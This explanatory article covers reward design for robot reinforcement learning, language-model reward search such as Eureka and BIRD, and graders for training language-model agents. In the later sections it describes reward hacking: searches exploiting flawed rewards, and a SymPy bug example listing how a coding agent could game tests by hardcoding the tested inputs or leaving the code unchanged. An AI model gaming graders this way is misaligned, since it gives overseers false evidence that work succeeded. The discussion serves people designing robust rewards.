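For an attempt that succeeds, the return is therefore minus the number of steps the robot still needs. The advantage compares the value function's predictions $N$ steps apart:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

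where $V(o_t)$ is the predicted return given the observation $o_t$. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 40. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If the second prediction is 70, the advantage is −20.

A good value function helps trace a failure to its cause. For example, a robot making espresso may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and fail only later, when it tries to lock the basket into the machine. The value function's prediction drops right after the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

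Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. For espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, a robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The robot practiced the box task in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Together, the rounds could have taken up to 320 hours of robot time, given the ten-minute limit on each attempt. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

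Corrections were not always necessary. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without them raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, and two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections brought its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not discover by itself. Taking over from the robot disrupts the attempt, and even an expert can't easily improve details such as overall speed this way.

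The reward comes from human raters, who judge each attempt on several measures of quality. The researchers combine these judgements into a label of success or failure. This requires much less design than an eight-term formula, but the failure penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$, still needs some thought. If a step lasts a fiftieth of a second, the robot loses about 10,000 points on a successful espresso that takes 200 seconds. With a failure penalty of only 5,000, it would score higher by dropping the portafilter immediately. Amin and colleagues avoid this by choosing a penalty large enough to give failed attempts low values.

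### Training only the hardest stage

RECAP retrains the whole model between rounds. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a quicker method for tasks that the model already performs mostly well but is not precise enough in the last millimetre. The large model first learns to compress its internal description of the scene into a short summary called an RL token. It then stays fixed while two much smaller networks learn on the robot, updating hundreds of times per second. One network, the actor, receives the RL token and the large model's proposed movement, and learns to adjust that movement. The other, the critic, estimates how good the result will be.

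A penalty keeps the actor close to the proposed movement unless the critic scores another movement higher. During training, the program also sometimes hides the proposal so that the actor can't just copy it.

The company tested this on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The most delicate stages became up to three times as fast. After the two-hour Ethernet session, the robot typically needed 66 steps to insert the cable, compared with 228 for the large model alone and 146 when a person steered the robot. Half of its insertions were faster than any of the human demonstrations. The robot achieved this with only 15 minutes of data, but it started with a pretrained model that could already bring the cable to the socket.

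### When the corrections are poor

RECAP labels every correction as good, which assumes the person always does the right thing. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, shows how this assumption can fail on a humanoid robot with many joints in its hands. Operators who took over close to a failure often hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to get used to the robot's position. A policy that copied their corrections did worse on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations.

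Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found the same problem on a simpler two-armed robot. Their model succeeded in 90% of trials at the final stage of plugging in a phone charger, but in 63% after further training to imitate an operator's corrections.

ROVE deals with this partly through the reward. It divides each correction into an adaptation stage, before the operator makes real progress, and a recovery stage. It applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, which gives low values to everything before that point but leaves the recovery's value unchanged.

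ROVE also changes how the value function learns. An ordinary value function predicts the average outcome, so hesitant and failed attempts can hide the fact that a good recovery is possible. ROVE minimises

$$\big|\,\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V\}\,\big|\,(\hat V - V)^2$$

where $V$ is the prediction, $\hat V$ is an estimate based on what happened next, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if that estimate is lower than the prediction and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, this gives the average. With a higher $\tau$, outcomes that were better than predicted count for more. For example, if half the attempts from some state return −100 and half return −500, the average is −300, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the prediction settles at −140. The drawback is that a few lucky recoveries can make a state look better than it is.

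Over three rounds of practice and corrections, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Each policy was tested in only 20 and 30 trials, respectively, so the overall improvement is fairly clear but smaller differences are not. In one comparison, moving the penalty to the moment of takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials.

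BEE takes a different approach, based on the observation that people correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. Like the RL-token method, it keeps the large model fixed and trains a small network to adjust its proposals. Another network learns from the corrections to predict how a person would change each proposal, and how much such changes vary. BEE then limits how far the policy may stray from the predicted correction, as measured by

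$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $a_i$ is one component of the policy's movement, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted correction, $\sigma_i$ is its predicted spread and $D$ is the number of components. On the charger task, the spread of people's corrections differed about threefold between the joints of the arm. The same deviation therefore counts roughly nine times as much for the most consistently corrected joint as for the least. Where people disagree with themselves, the policy has more freedom to follow the reward.

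Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with their own version of the RL-token method and with DSRL, which steers the large model without using corrections. Every method had 90 attempts at each real task and 45 at the simulated one.

| Task | Large model alone | DSRL | RL tokens | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
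| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The charger and cloth results cover only the final, delicate stage of the task. The RL-token method has no public code, so Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it. With about three times as much data, their version reached 96.7% on the charger. This suggests that BEE's advantage there is faster learning, not better final performance.

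They also tried HIL-SERL on the snack packet and the bowl, where it never succeeded even though the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with the Berkeley results, because the tasks in this comparison take up to a minute. Most of those at Berkeley took less than ten seconds, so an hour or two of training there allowed many more attempts. HIL-SERL also had to learn each policy without a pretrained robot model, and 90 attempts are very few for that.

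### What do the savings cost?

All five systems learn from far less practice than a policy that starts from nothing, but each needs other things instead.

| System | Preparation | People's work during practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | About 1,200 labelled examples and 20 to 30 demonstrations per task | Watching, correcting and sometimes resetting | 1 to 2.5 hours, or 6 for the timing belt |
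| RECAP | Pretrained robot model and demonstrations of the task | Labelling every attempt, correcting some, resetting | Hundreds of attempts per round |
| RL tokens | Pretrained robot model | Optional corrections | 15 minutes of data in two hours (Ethernet) |
| ROVE | Pretrained robot model and demonstrations of the task | Correcting with motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset, while a supervisor watches for failures | Three rounds |
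| BEE | Pretrained robot model, 200 to 900 demonstrations and about 20 attempts with corrections per task | Correcting 12% to 65% of steps, and pressing a button to signal success on most tasks | 70 attempts (25 in simulation) |

HIL-SERL requires the least to get started. A team needs a robot, a remote control and an attentive operator for an afternoon. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues also tried learning from scratch, the success rate was 0% without the operator's help and 100% with it. For a task such as plugging in a charger, this very likely takes less work than tuning a dense reward by hand.

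The systems with a pretrained model also need much more human time to train that model, though many tasks can share it. RECAP's model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even 10,000 hours is about five years of full-time work for one person. The operator's time is harder to share, since a person who has to be ready to take over can't supervise many robots at once.

These methods also require a person who can do the task by controlling the robot. A person can insert a plug this way, but nobody could steer every joint of a running robot by hand or control a tokamak's coils fast enough. For such tasks, designers still rely mostly on simulators and written rewards.

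The reward becomes simpler, but someone still has to define success for each task, and then train a classifier, label attempts or press a button. For the cloth, Zhao and colleagues went back to a dense reward. They wrote a program that measures how well the cloth and the frame overlap in the camera image, and counted an overlap score above 0.85 as success. Success labels, like judgements of video clips, miss what people can't see, such as slow wear on a socket.

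Each method's developers also ran its main tests, on between 2 and 12 tasks, and three of the four teams work for companies that build robots or robot models. BEE's tests of other groups' methods are not independent either, because its developers had more reason to tune their own system. All four teams found that human help greatly reduces the practice a robot needs, but the ranking of the methods is much less certain.

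A correction may also help only in situations much like the one in which the person gave it. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the operator to explain each correction in words, for instance that a mug should stay upright while the robot puts it down. A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recorded movements into a short program that checks whether the rule currently applies and calculates a penalty, based for example on how far the mug is tilting. The penalty works much like a reward function with its sign reversed, except that a language model wrote it. The robot's own model, which needs no retraining, then proposes several movements, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots made 61.0% progress through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best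 method.

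## Can language models write the reward function?

Language models wrote the penalty for tilting the mug and the first draft of the charger's eight-term reward. They suit the job because a reward function is a short program and they write code well. But nobody can reliably tell from the code alone what behaviour a reward will produce. Most systems therefore automate the whole trial-and-error loop, which researchers call iterative reward design. A model proposes rewards, a program trains a policy on each one, and the model revises the rewards after seeing the results.

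### Eureka

The system that most later work builds on is Eureka, from 2023. Ma and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Each one also reports the value of its separate terms.
2. PPO trains a policy on every reward function that runs without errors.
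3. The program scores each policy on the task metric and picks the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, its score and a summary of how each term changed during training, then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards, for a total of 400. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four in their sessions.

The summary in the last step helps the model find the faulty part of a reward. For example, if one term stays flat throughout training, it may be too small to matter or too hard to earn. When the researchers gave the model only the task score, performance fell by 28.6% on average across nine tasks.

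The Eureka paper reports that, across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of tasks, by an average of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29. The PPO settings favored the experts' rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of being able to pick from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that decided the final comparison.

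Eureka's rewards mostly had little in common with the experts' rewards. The search did better still when it started from an expert's reward rather than from scratch, even if that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them, which fits the mistakes in the Hungry Thirsty study.

People still designed part of the training. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, the researchers first trained it to turn the pen to random positions, then to spin it. A policy trained from scratch on a Eureka reward did not complete a single spin.

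Eureka also depends on having a good metric. For a running humanoid, the metric was speed, and the policy trained with Eureka's best reward reached 7.53. The researchers then replaced the metric with a person's written comments on the humanoid's gait. The new policy reached 5.58, but 15 of 20 viewers preferred it because it looked more stable.

### Letting a model watch the robot

In one test, a humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package there. The metric counts this as a success, and statistics about the reward terms don't show whether the package was thrown or pushed.

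The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues presented in June 2026, adds a vision-language model, GPT-5, that looks at the behaviour. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes a reward term for each. After training, it looks at images from three attempts by each policy, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The agent keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward.

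In one round, the humanoid leaned its body against the package instead of using its hands. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact, rewrote the subtask to require both hands, and multiplied the reward for moving the package by

$$c = \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure the contact of each hand. Pushing with only one hand, or with the chest, then earned nothing.

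Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with the benchmarks' own sparse and dense rewards, and with a version of Eureka that also used GPT-5 and had the same training budget. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos on a five-point scale and converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1.

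| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, sparse | 17% | 0.28 | – | – |
| Hand-written, dense | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | Slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

On the tabletop tasks, watching the robot made little difference overall, but only the Reward Design Agent learned to plug in the charger. On the humanoid tasks, watching improved the robot's behavior but not its success rate. Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time and tested each addition on the charger and package tasks. Visual feedback raised success from 55% to 83% and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing each task into subtasks then raised success to 100%.

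The alignment scores are probably somewhat too favourable to the new system, because it selects rewards using one language model's judgement of the behaviour, and another model from the same company then grades the result. Eureka doesn't use such judgements. No people rated the videos. The new system also had trouble with a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

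### What a search costs

These systems replace a designer's time with computation. The charger search took a billion training steps. A search for a humanoid task uses

$$5 \text{ rounds} \times 8 \text{ rewards} \times 10 \text{ million steps} = 400 \text{ million steps}$$

A ManiSkill search takes 20 to 40 hours on one graphics processor, and a humanoid search takes 240 to 360 hours. Eight processors would finish the humanoid search in one to two days. Kim and colleagues estimate that tuning a walking robot's reward by hand often takes months. These times aren't directly comparable, because the robots and tasks differ and the humanoid succeeded in fewer than half its attempts.

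Cutting the number of candidates saves computation but makes the search much less reliable. On the charger and package tasks, success was 20% with one candidate per round, 51% with two and 100% with eight.

### Racing without a metric

For some tasks, such as racing fairly in Gran Turismo, nobody can write the metric either. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, therefore built a search that needs no metric. (The lead author, Michel Ma, is not the Ma who led Eureka.) It works like this:

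1. A language model reads a description of the task and a list of the variables in the game, then writes a batch of rewards.
2. A filter checks how well each reward agrees with earlier judgements of racing clips, using essentially the same agreement score as the Lunar Lander study. Only the best candidates go on to training.
3. After training, a vision-language model compares every pair of agents using video and driving data. The Bradley-Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking.
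4. A person watches only the top agent and writes comments, which go into the next round.

The filter matters because a full training run takes about ten days. Michel Ma and colleagues cut the runs during the search to about two days each and fully trained only the final agent. An agent hasn't finished learning after two days, but they found that this was usually enough to tell which agent was better.

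They report that the search produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, as well as new driving styles from written descriptions. This is impressive for a task with no metric, since experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over years. But the main tests used one car on one track, and the person giving comments was one of the researchers. The researchers also had to name and document the game's variables clearly before the language model could use them. And the system reused the existing learning algorithm and simulator, on which Sony's engineers had spent a great deal of effort.

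### Designing the observations too

The reward is only one of the things a designer has to specify. In Park and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 struggled to write both the reward and the observations. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, tried this again with a newer model and a longer search. Their system, LIMEN, looks for

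$$(\phi^*, R^*) = \arg\max_{\phi,\,R} F(A(\phi, R))$$

where $\phi$ is a program that turns the simulator's state into the agent's observations. $R$, $A$ and $F$ are the reward, the training procedure and the task metric, as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 30 pairs of programs, one after another. An archive keeps the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity, so that the search doesn't just polish a single design.

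The researchers tested three grid puzzles and two robot tasks. In the medium puzzle, the agent had to put one object next to another, but its standard observation listed only the contents of nearby squares. Searching only for a better reward gave 19% success, while designing the observations as well gave 99%. The reward mattered more for a robot arm that had to follow a moving point. A better reward alone gave 70% success, while better observations alone gave 0% because the agent almost never received the sparse reward.

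Designing both was the only approach that never failed completely, but it wasn't always the best. It reached only 45% on the arm. Jaswal and colleagues think the model gave the agent too many observations there, as it did in the easy puzzle, where the agent received 174 numbers but only had to pick up an object.

Results also varied between searches. The researchers ran the search five times on the hardest puzzle. Two runs found designs that worked 76% and 69% of the time, and the other three never got above 10%, so a user who ran only one search probably wouldn't have found a useful design. The headline figure of 85% comes from retraining the best of the five designs for longer.

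Each search cost 3 to 11 dollars in language-model fees and took one to seven hours on a graphics processor. Running five searches and keeping the best is reasonable at that price if the user has a metric for comparing them.

One of the model's discoveries shows why it is hard to give general advice about rewards. A four-legged robot had to stay in place while something pushed it. An early reward function gave credit for returning to the starting point only when the robot was upright. Removing that condition and adding some observations raised the success rate from 32% to 55%, because the robot could now learn to recover while still unsteady. By contrast, the Reward Design Agent had fixed the humanoid's pushing by adding a similar condition.

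### Which refinements help?

Since Eureka, researchers have proposed many changes to the loop, and their papers usually report beating previous systems. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges past rewards in a tree so that the search can return to a promising early version, and reports better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks. Liu and colleagues store individual reward terms in a shared pool and return to the last good version after a failed round. Their method beat its strongest competitors, which included RF-Agent, by 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on tasks for robot hands.

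These comparisons are hard to add up, because the papers use different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an October paper from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs the methods under the same conditions. It compares six:

| Method | How it differs |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best reward from each round |
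| REvolve | Lets several groups of rewards evolve separately |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier rewards |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and fits their weights |
| CARD | Trains on only one reward per round, after a cheap check |
| Reward Design Agent | Uses a vision-language model instead of the task score |

The researchers tested them on 21 tasks from four sets: ten for a robot arm (Meta-World), five for simple simulated robots (MuJoCo), four for a robot that assists a patient (Assistax), and two from HumanoidBench. CARD ran only on the first two sets. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search. Within each set, all the methods used the same learning algorithm.

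REvolve did best on every set except HumanoidBench, where the Reward Design Agent beat it. Otherwise, no method was consistently and clearly better than another. CARD trained only a tenth as many policies and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

They then switched 30 individual design choices on, one at a time, in Eureka, CARD and the Reward Design Agent, using nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

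- Keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version.
- Giving the language model a summary of the results.
- Using task success to score candidates.
- Letting the model see the last four exchanges of the search.

Many plausible ideas showed no clear benefit, including supplying the environment's source code, adding tips on reward design, and listing subtasks in the instructions. They may still be useful, because testing on only nine tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty, and a model as capable as Claude Opus 5 may not need tips that helped GPT-4. With 30 comparisons, one of the four successes could also be due to chance.

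More rounds of feedback didn't always help either. The researchers gave Eureka 16 candidates for each of the ten Meta-World tasks and varied how many rounds they were spread over. The number of rounds made no difference on seven tasks, but on the other three, which were harder, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. This is consistent with LIMEN, where 30 independent attempts at the medium puzzle averaged a 2% success rate, while the best design from a search with feedback reached 97%. Feedback seems to matter mainly when the model's first attempts fail.

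The researchers built a simple recipe, ERA-U, by starting with the Reward Design Agent and trying 24 configurations on four difficult tasks. ERA-U makes five changes to the agent. The language model describes the reward idea before writing the code. The program keeps the policy version that scored highest on its own reward. The vision-language model scores each attempt twice, on a finer scale. It also receives numerical measurements with the images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates with the benchmark's own measure.

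ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat the system it came from. The researchers expect that more searching would easily improve on the recipe, and they don't recommend it as a finished method.

ERA-S, Eureka and most of the others chose their rewards using a simple test of success on Meta-World. On the other three sets, they ranked candidates by the return on the benchmark's hand-written reward. The language model never saw that reward, but the search still relied on someone having written it. For a new task, a designer would need to supply a measure of similar quality, or use a system like ERA-U that relies on a vision-language model.

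### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

Two BIRD researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully the policy completed the task in each clip. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips and gives a measure of how closely the two rankings agree (1 is full agreement).

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
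|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The agreement is good for Meta-World, where anyone can see whether the arm has pressed a button. It is poor for Assistax and HumanoidBench, though the reasons differ between the two.

In Assistax, the human raters were often too generous. They could see the robot's arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right spot or how hard it pressed. One policy for scratching an itch scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

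HumanoidBench's hand-written reward was too generous. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both scored about as well as the nine policies. The flaw was therefore in the reward, and the automated search had exploited it.

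This is a small study by people who knew its purpose, and the figure for Assistax is very uncertain. The raters also agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it completed the task (0.83). But one policy that crushes a patient's arm is enough to show that a high score doesn't make a policy safe.

A vision-language model isn't yet a reliable substitute for the score. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as the human raters on poor and middling policies. On good ones, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, the model becomes less accurate when the search has to distinguish good policies from very good ones. Claude also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests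 giving these models measurements such as speed or force when the task depends on them.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *ROOT* when they taught robots particular gaits. Three vision-language models gave an average rating of 3.94 out of 5 to a four-legged robot's trot, which was produced by an earlier method used for comparison. The same trot scored 0% on a separate measure that combined survival, speed, smoothness and the order of the footfalls.

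ROOT keeps a record of every reward it has tried, including failures, along with a model's comments on the resulting videos. In its developers' tests on three gaits, accuracy averaged 51% with this record, 11% without it, and 2% without either the record or the video comments. People preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait, so its advantage was sometimes negligible.

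Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran one of the trotting policies on a real four-legged robot. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the policy kept a steadier rhythm than both the manufacturer's controller and one trained on a hand-written reward, though the manufacturer's controller kept diagonal pairs of legs more closely in step. A reward written by a language model can therefore lead to a usable policy on hardware, at least for walking on a robot that already has a good simulator.

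### What people still have to do

Someone has to describe the task accurately. The description of the trot specified which diagonal pairs of legs should move together, so its writer had to know what a trot is. The BIRD researchers found mistakes in some of their own task descriptions only when people inspected the results. A language model can fill in many details that a designer leaves out, but it may omit the requirement that an assistive robot press gently, and a search that never measures force can't correct that omission.

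Someone also has to supply a trustworthy metric or judge. When success is simple to test, as with the charger, a metric is easier to write than a dense reward. When it isn't, much of the difficulty of writing a reward remains, because an automated search tries dozens or hundreds of rewards and is more likely than an engineer to find one that exploits a flaw in the metric. A designer who knows about a danger can add a limit on force, as Kim and colleagues did for walking robots, and should watch the finished policy from an angle that shows what matters.

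Nearly all of these systems also need a simulator. Even one of BIRD's smaller searches, at 40 million steps, would take a real arm about 46 days at ten actions a second. LIMEN's programs also read exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. For a task that is hard to simulate, such as draping a cloth, it may still be quicker to demonstrate the task and correct the robot than to have a language model search for a reward.

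## Does training language-model agents face the same bottleneck?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running commands or clicking through a website. Developers usually train such agents with much simpler rewards than walking robots need. A grader, either a program or another model, scores the finished attempt, often as just pass or fail.

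An untrained agent facing 20 two-way choices would learn almost nothing from a reward this sparse. A language model can learn from it because the model has already been trained on a huge amount of human text and code, so on many tasks it succeeds some of the time before reinforcement learning begins. That earlier training plays much the same role as the demonstrations did for the robot arms.

### How often does the model have to succeed?

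If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts include at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | In 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

Many developers use GRPO, a relative of PPO that makes the model try the same task several times and compares the results. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

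$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If one attempt in 16 passes, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so training makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 pass, so a task with a success rate of 95% is as likely to be useless as one with a rate of 5%.

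Someone therefore has to find tasks of the right difficulty. In a post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and startups that build training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become learnable as the model improves. The same person suggested dropping a task once its success rate reaches about 70%. A rate of 0% can also mean the task is impossible, so one founder wanted another person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer.

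This is also environment shaping. Choosing a bug that the model fixes one time in 20 has the same purpose as starting the robot arm 5 centimetres above the socket.

### What does a training task cost?

The amount of design work behind a robot's reward is mostly guesswork, but companies buy and sell the results of this work for language models, so there it has a price. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, including the grader, with rare cases of $20,000 for complex software tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

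Developers also have to pay for the environments in which agents train. An agent learning to use a website, for example, needs a copy of the site to practise on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the typical price of a copy at about $20,000 and counts more than 35 companies that build training environments. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in the following year.

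Computation is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an estimate for a single task. If the model makes 64 attempts, each using 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at $15 per million, one training run costs

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize argues that laboratories should pay more for good tasks, since a bad one wastes the computation. The company would benefit from that conclusion, and the token price and number of runs are assumptions, but the reasoning is sound.

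Maintaining quality may be a tighter limit than money. Barber and Denain compare the reported billion dollars with OpenAI's projected research computing bill of about $19 billion for 2026. They still call creating tasks a key bottleneck, because quality is hard to maintain as the number of tasks grows. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Reward hacking was the most common worry in the interviews, and another founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust against it.

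### Kinds of grader

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on training models to write, repair and test code. It divides rewards into checks by a tool, comparisons with a reference answer, and judgements by a trained model. The table includes the main graders from the survey and two that are common outside programming.

| Grader | How it scores an attempt | Main weakness |
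|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Runs the code and checks what it does | Says nothing about behaviour that the tests leave out |
| Answer checker | Compares a final answer, such as a number, with the known one | Accepts a right answer reached by wrong reasoning |
| Similarity score | Measures how closely the text or code resembles a reference | Resemblance doesn't imply correctness |
| Rubric | A model awards points for each item on a written list | Depends on the list and on the model's judgement |
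| Preference model | Predicts which of two answers people would prefer | Rewards answers that merely look good |

Masud and colleagues recommend starting with the most reliable check a task allows. For a complete program, that usually means running it. A code fragment that can't run on its own needs a similarity score or a preference model. If the chosen check gives only sparse rewards, designers can add shaping rewards, as long as these can't make up for a failed test.

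Preference models work like the reward models trained on pairs of clips, except that people compare written answers. They made modern chatbots possible, but Christiano, who helped develop the method, calls it "extremely difficult to scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* and expects it to break down at some point.

### One bug and its possible rewards

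A real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how much room for error there is. One of its functions finds the numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. For $a = 289$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, the function should return 0, because 289 is a multiple of 17, but it missed this solution. Suppose a designer wants to train a model on fixing the bug. Each of these rewards has a loophole:

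- Code that runs without errors: the model can leave everything as it is, because the faulty code already runs.
- Similarity to the fix that a programmer wrote: a near-copy with one wrong symbol scores well, while a correct fix written differently scores badly.
- A test of the example in the bug report: the model can add a line that returns 0 for exactly those three inputs.
- The share of all tests passed: if 19 of 20 tests already passed before the fix, changing nothing earns 0.95.
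- A model's rating of readability: neat, well-explained code that doesn't work can still score highly.

The designer can close most of these loopholes by requiring the code to pass every test, with many inputs that the model can't see. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned that the model may still find the programmer's fix in a later version of the code if the designer forgets to remove it.

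Combining the rewards can reopen the loopholes. Suppose the designer takes an equal average of three scores between 0 and 1, for passing all the tests, similarity and readability. A correct but unusual fix might score 1, 0.2 and 0.5, which averages 0.57. A wrong near-copy might score 0, 0.95 and 0.9, which averages 0.62. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums like this one are common. They recommend making the secondary scores count only if the tests pass, for example with

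$$r = T\,(1 + 0.2\,Q)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is the readability score. The wrong fix then earns nothing, however readable it is. One system in the survey, Posterior-GRPO, uses the same principle to reward good reasoning only when the resulting code works.

### How often are the tests themselves wrong?

The SymPy bug is part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that many laboratories used to compare models. The tests for this problem came from the programmer's original change, which fixed three bugs, but the problem description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

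OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the set that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description did not require. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave this function another name failed.
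- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, as with the SymPy bug.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit focused on problems that were hard for models, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is at least 16% of all 500. These problems were flawed even though three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove such flaws.

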